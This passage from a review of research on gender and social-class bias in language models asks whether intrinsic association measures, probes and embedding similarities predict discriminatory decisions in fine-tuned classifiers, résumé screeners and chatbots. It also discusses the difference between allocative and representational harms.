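The relationship was much weaker at first for predicting occupations from biographies. The table shows the correlation between the gap in true positive rate and the share of women in each occupation, where 0 means no link. The final column gives this correlation after the researchers kept RoBERTa's vectors fixed and trained a new final layer on the original data.

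| Change to the training biographies | Compression | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Repeat examples until the sexes are equal in each occupation | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drop examples until the sexes are equal in each occupation | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Remove names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples made the decisions much less biased but left gender almost as easy to extract. The final layer had learned to rely on gender less, and a new final layer trained on the original data relied on it again. Training only the final layer on balanced data also reduced the bias, so decisions can become fairer while RoBERTa's representation stays the same.

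In this experiment, compression predicted the bias that returned after retraining better than the bias already present in the decisions. It accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in the total gap before retraining and 45 per cent afterwards. Measuring compression would therefore be useful to a vendor whose customers train their own screeners on its embeddings. The decisions are better evidence for an employer that wants to know whether its current screener discriminates.

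### What survives fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a language model pre-trained on general text, meaning they train it further on their own examples. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that the pre-trained model's biases carry over into the resulting system. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks: predicting occupations from biographies without pronouns, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

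The results initially appeared to support the hypothesis. Across the 28 occupations, the pre-trained model's association of each occupation with "she" or "he" correlated at 0.43 with the gap in true positive rates after fine-tuning. For toxic comments, where the measure was how negatively the model completed sentences about 50 identity terms, the correlation was 0.59.

Changing the pre-trained model should then have changed the result, but it mostly didn't. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings, debiased them by removing a gender subspace, and replaced the model with an untrained one. The gap for each occupation hardly changed, and the untrained model's gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with the original's. The classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one, however strongly the researchers debiased the embeddings.

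The likely explanation is a common cause. Web pages used for pre-training and biographies used for fine-tuning both describe a world in which most nurses are women, so the model's associations and the classifier's errors follow the same pattern even if one doesn't produce the other. The researchers checked this with a regression of the form

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (association before fine-tuning) + β₂ × (share of women in the fine-tuning data) + other terms

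where the TPR ratio is women's true positive rate divided by men's. A 10 per cent rise in the share of women went with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio. Reducing the association by 0.3, about as much as debiasing did for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5 per cent.

Training a linear résumé screener can undo a change to the vectors. Suppose one number in each résumé's vector is 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, and recruiters rated men 2 points higher on average. If the screener has no other information, training gives this number a weight of 2, which reproduces the gap because 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. If the number is halved to 0.25 and −0.25, training raises the weight to 4. The association is half as strong, but the gap in scores is still 2 points. A penalty on large weights would reduce the gap somewhat, and the gap would disappear if the number were exactly zero for everyone.

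This may also explain why the correlation was so high in the pronoun task, even though Katô and Miyao trained a new system for each set of vectors. Each system probably learns a general way of comparing pronouns with nouns rather than a separate weight for "nurse", so it is less able to compensate for a change in that word's vector.

An employer may not be able to solve the problem just by balancing its data. When Steed and colleagues equalised the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the gaps after fine-tuning still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. The researchers suggest that the share of women in an occupation is a proxy for other differences in the text, such as the contexts in which words appear. Orgad and colleagues got a much better result by dropping examples to balance the data, possibly because their biographies still contained pronouns and balancing broke the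 link between pronoun and occupation.

Some results show more transfer. Steed and colleagues found that untrained or noisy models had a slightly lower median bias on toxic comments, although the largest biases remained. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) reduced bias through an extra round of fine-tuning before the final one, instead of adjusting the embeddings, and report that this is promising, though challenges remain. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) studied an older type of language model that reads words in order, and found that changing the gender bias in its input embeddings also changed its downstream bias. Transfer therefore happens in some systems, but an association score does not indicate whether it will happen in a particular one.

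### Predicting ratings and predicting decisions

Two papers from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about language models. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, report that associations measured inside a model can predict its output. The Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) puts a word into a neutral sentence and records the model's raw score z for each of a fixed set of possible next words. The association between target word t and next word v is

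p(v, t) = e^z(v, t) / [sum of e^z(u, t) over all words u in the set]

If the set contained only "poetry" and "algebra", with scores of 3 and 1 after "woman", their shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. A word that scores highly after every target also gets a large share each time. The version of RPAM that imitates WEAT largely cancels this out by comparing the shares for two lists of targets.

Hodel and colleagues used RPAM to measure how much more strongly a 7-billion-parameter chatbot from Mistral associated each of 398 words with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. They then asked the chatbot to rate each word's pleasantness from one to five. The rank correlation between the RPAM scores and the ratings was 0.73. On film reviews, RPAM's classifications also agreed well with those of two other models. RPAM reproduced all ten WEAT associations in each of the three models the researchers tested.

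The correlation of 0.73 shows that an internal measure can predict what a model writes when the model is asked about the association itself. It is weaker evidence about discrimination, because most of the words and reviews have nothing to do with social groups, and a model rating a word has no other evidence to consider. Human ratings from 1986 predicted the chatbot's answers better than RPAM did, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers also chose their sentence templates by testing them on GPT-2 with some of the same data, so the GPT-2 results may look somewhat better than they should.

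*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) examined models' decisions using Chilean surnames. Some of these surnames are concentrated in Santiago's wealthy neighbourhoods, so they can act as proxies for social class. The study compared ten such elite surnames with ten common ones, and included ten rare ones to check whether models were reacting to status or to rarity.

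To measure association, the researcher gave each model a surname and had it distribute 100 probability points across levels of university prestige, then do the same for types of secondary school. To measure treatment, the researcher had the model score 192 invented profiles for university admission, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with no name, with an elite surname and with a common surname, but was otherwise unchanged. In the table, association is how many more points the model gave to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, and the decision effect is in standard deviations.

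| Model | Association | Decision effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

The association was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano, and in all eight models when the comparison was with rare surnames. In five models, the effect on decisions was small enough to count as equivalent to zero, using a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations set in advance. The two GPT models' results were too imprecise to show whether their effects were equivalent to zero. Llama 4 Maverick's decisions slightly favoured elite surnames, although its association was among the weakest.

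Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong positive relationship; its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Most of the decision effects are also close to zero, which left almost no variation for the associations to predict. A comparison of 80 individual pairs of surnames within the models gave a correlation of 0.065, which is also not significant.

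The results for individual models are more informative than the correlation. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points higher for status but scored the profiles almost identically. When the researcher let it decline to guess, it still inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the common or rare ones. The association was strong but had no measurable effect on these decisions.

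Surnames may have had little effect because each profile gave four clear pieces of evidence and the main task specified how to weigh them. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the correct ones. Removing the explicit weights didn't produce a reliable advantage for elite surnames either, but the profiles still contained the same evidence. By contrast, Bai and colleagues' word-association test predicted decisions in which the model had to choose between two people with nothing else to distinguish them. An association probably matters more when there is little evidence or the applicants are nearly equal, which is common near the cutoff for an interview.

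The researcher had planned to repeat some runs and to try the prompts in English, but cancelled both when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75. The study measures association from a model's answers to prompts, so it doesn't test measures such as RPAM that use a model's internal scores. Other proxies may also behave differently. In the matched guise experiments, for example, dialect affected the models' decisions as well as their adjectives.

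### Perfect probes and mostly neutral text

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) analyses a statistical reason why probes can fail to predict behaviour. Researchers often test probes on counterfactual pairs, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every sentence states the person's group. Hai and Li tested probes for gender, race, religion and age on such pairs in six language models, and all 24 probes had an AUC of 1.000. When only 30 per cent of the sentences mentioned the group, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

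Their explanation starts with the share α of texts that contain an explicit marker of the group. The vectors of marked texts form two clusters, one for each group, and those of neutral texts lie midway between them. The distance s is the gap between the clusters' centres, measured relative to the spread within each cluster. The highest possible AUC is

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

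where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The three terms cover the possible outcomes of drawing one text from each group. Suppose the clusters are so far apart that a probe never confuses marked texts, and 30 per cent of texts are marked. In 9 per cent of draws both texts are marked, and the probe ranks them correctly. In 42 per cent exactly one is marked, and the ranking is still correct because neutral texts score in the middle. In the remaining 49 per cent neither is marked, and the ranking is correct half the time by chance. The AUC is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. The real probes came close to this limit, and Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to training on only 300 sentences.

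The probe scores lower on mixed text because most of the sentences have no gender to detect, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model contains less gender information. Under the theory's assumptions, a nonlinear probe could not do better.

The perfect scores on counterfactual pairs also can't predict which models will treat people more unequally, because every model gets 1.000. The distance s ranged from about 8 to 40, but the AUC barely reflects this variation because it is at least 0.997 for any s above 4. Hai and Li suggest that this helps explain why intrinsic measures correlate poorly with behaviour, since tests typically use marked text while much of the text that systems process is unmarked. That seems plausible for probes, but Hai and Li didn't measure any decisions.

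The theory also gives the number of texts an audit needs. When the clusters are far apart, the best possible probe on n texts has an even chance of detecting the group at the 5 per cent significance level if the marked share is about 1.645/√(3n). With 300 texts, that share is 5.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent of texts are marked, the auditor needs about 9,000 texts for the same chance. A probe that finds nothing in a smaller sample is weak evidence that the vectors contain no group information.

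The "realistic" text in these experiments consisted of template sentences, and the neutral ones had random group labels, so by design they contained no proxies. With résumés, by contrast, BigBird could still predict gender well after researchers had removed names, gendered words and hobbies. The theory therefore describes explicit markers such as "she" better than information spread thinly over hundreds of ordinary words.

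### When similarity is the decision

Some screening systems turn the job advertisement and each résumé into embeddings, then rank the résumés by their cosine similarity to the advertisement. The ranking depends directly on the geometry of the embeddings, because there is no trained classifier whose weights could ignore or reverse an association. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied this kind of screening in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites that paper in its own study of recruitment.

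The effect of a name is easy to calculate in the simplest version, where a résumé's vector is the average of its n word vectors. Let j be the vector for the job advertisement. Replacing the name "John" with "Amy" changes the dot product of résumé and advertisement by

(Amy · j − John · j) / n

If "John" has a dot product of 0.3 with the advertisement, "Amy" has 0.1 and the résumé has 100 words, replacing "John" with "Amy" changes the score by −0.002. This ignores the name's slight effect on the length of the résumé's vector. If 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.70, each place in the ranking is worth 0.0001, so Amy ranks 20 places below John with the same résumé. If the company interviews the top 50 and John would rank between 31st and 50th, Amy would not get an interview.

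When a system ranks résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement, a stronger association between men's names and that advertisement means more unequal treatment, if everything else stays the same. But a WEAT score may measure a different association. The score for "career" and "family" words could be high even if men's and women's names are equally close to an advertisement for a plumber. In a contextual model, a name can also change the vectors of the words around it. An auditor can avoid both problems by swapping the names on real résumés and ranking them again, which is no harder than running WEAT.

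*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared the yes-or-no decisions that thirteen chatbot models made about men's and women's résumés. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had no detectable gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. The paper suggests that training models to behave acceptably may have moved their decisions towards women and minority candidates. If a model like Claude 3 Haiku still associates men with careers, an association test would predict discrimination in the wrong direction.

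Adding any name also changes some models' ratings. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical nameless ones. Adding either a man's or a woman's name lowered one Gemini model's ratings of an underqualified applicant and raised a Claude model's ratings of a well-qualified one. Qwen 3.7 Max also scored the Chilean profiles lower when they had a surname, whether elite, common or rare. Association tests compare one group with another, so they can't detect an effect that all the groups share.

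### Unequal allocation and demeaning portrayal

All these comparisons treat an association as a sign of some further harm, such as a lost interview. Researchers call such harms allocative, because a system distributes opportunities, resources or quality of service unequally. Representational harms are demeaning or misleading portrayals of a group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that their tasks covered only allocative harms, and that intrinsic measures may relate differently to systems that generate text.

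An association may itself be a representational harm. If a writing assistant regularly calls nurses "she" and engineers "he", it repeats a stereotype to its users even if nobody loses a job as a result. A test of how probable those pronouns are is therefore fairly direct evidence of the harm. Steed and colleagues found little transfer to classification, but they likewise say that their results don't absolve language models or their owners of representational harms.

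It is hard to say whether a hidden vector can demean anyone, since no one reads it. Orgad and colleagues consider bias in a representation "only theoretically harmful" without evidence from a concrete task. Katô and Miyao also find it unclear what harm intrinsic measures capture. This objection applies most strongly to cosines between hidden vectors and least to tests of the words a model produces. RPAM falls in between because it measures the probabilities from which a model generates text, but settings such as temperature also affect what users see.

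Abdullah X argues that researchers' claims about harm should match what they measured. In the Chilean study, a model that readily assigns people to social classes by surname may portray them badly in a conversation, even though it scores their applications fairly. The association is evidence that a model may portray people badly, but in most of the models tested it did not predict well whether the model would score applications unfairly.

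The two harms can also occur together. A filter that mistakes African American English for hate speech removes harmless posts, which makes the people who wrote them less visible and treats their way of speaking as hateful. A portrayal can lead to an unequal decision later. If a program drafts reference letters that describe women as warm and men as leaders, an employer who reads them may choose the men, and an audit of the employer's own screener would not find the cause.
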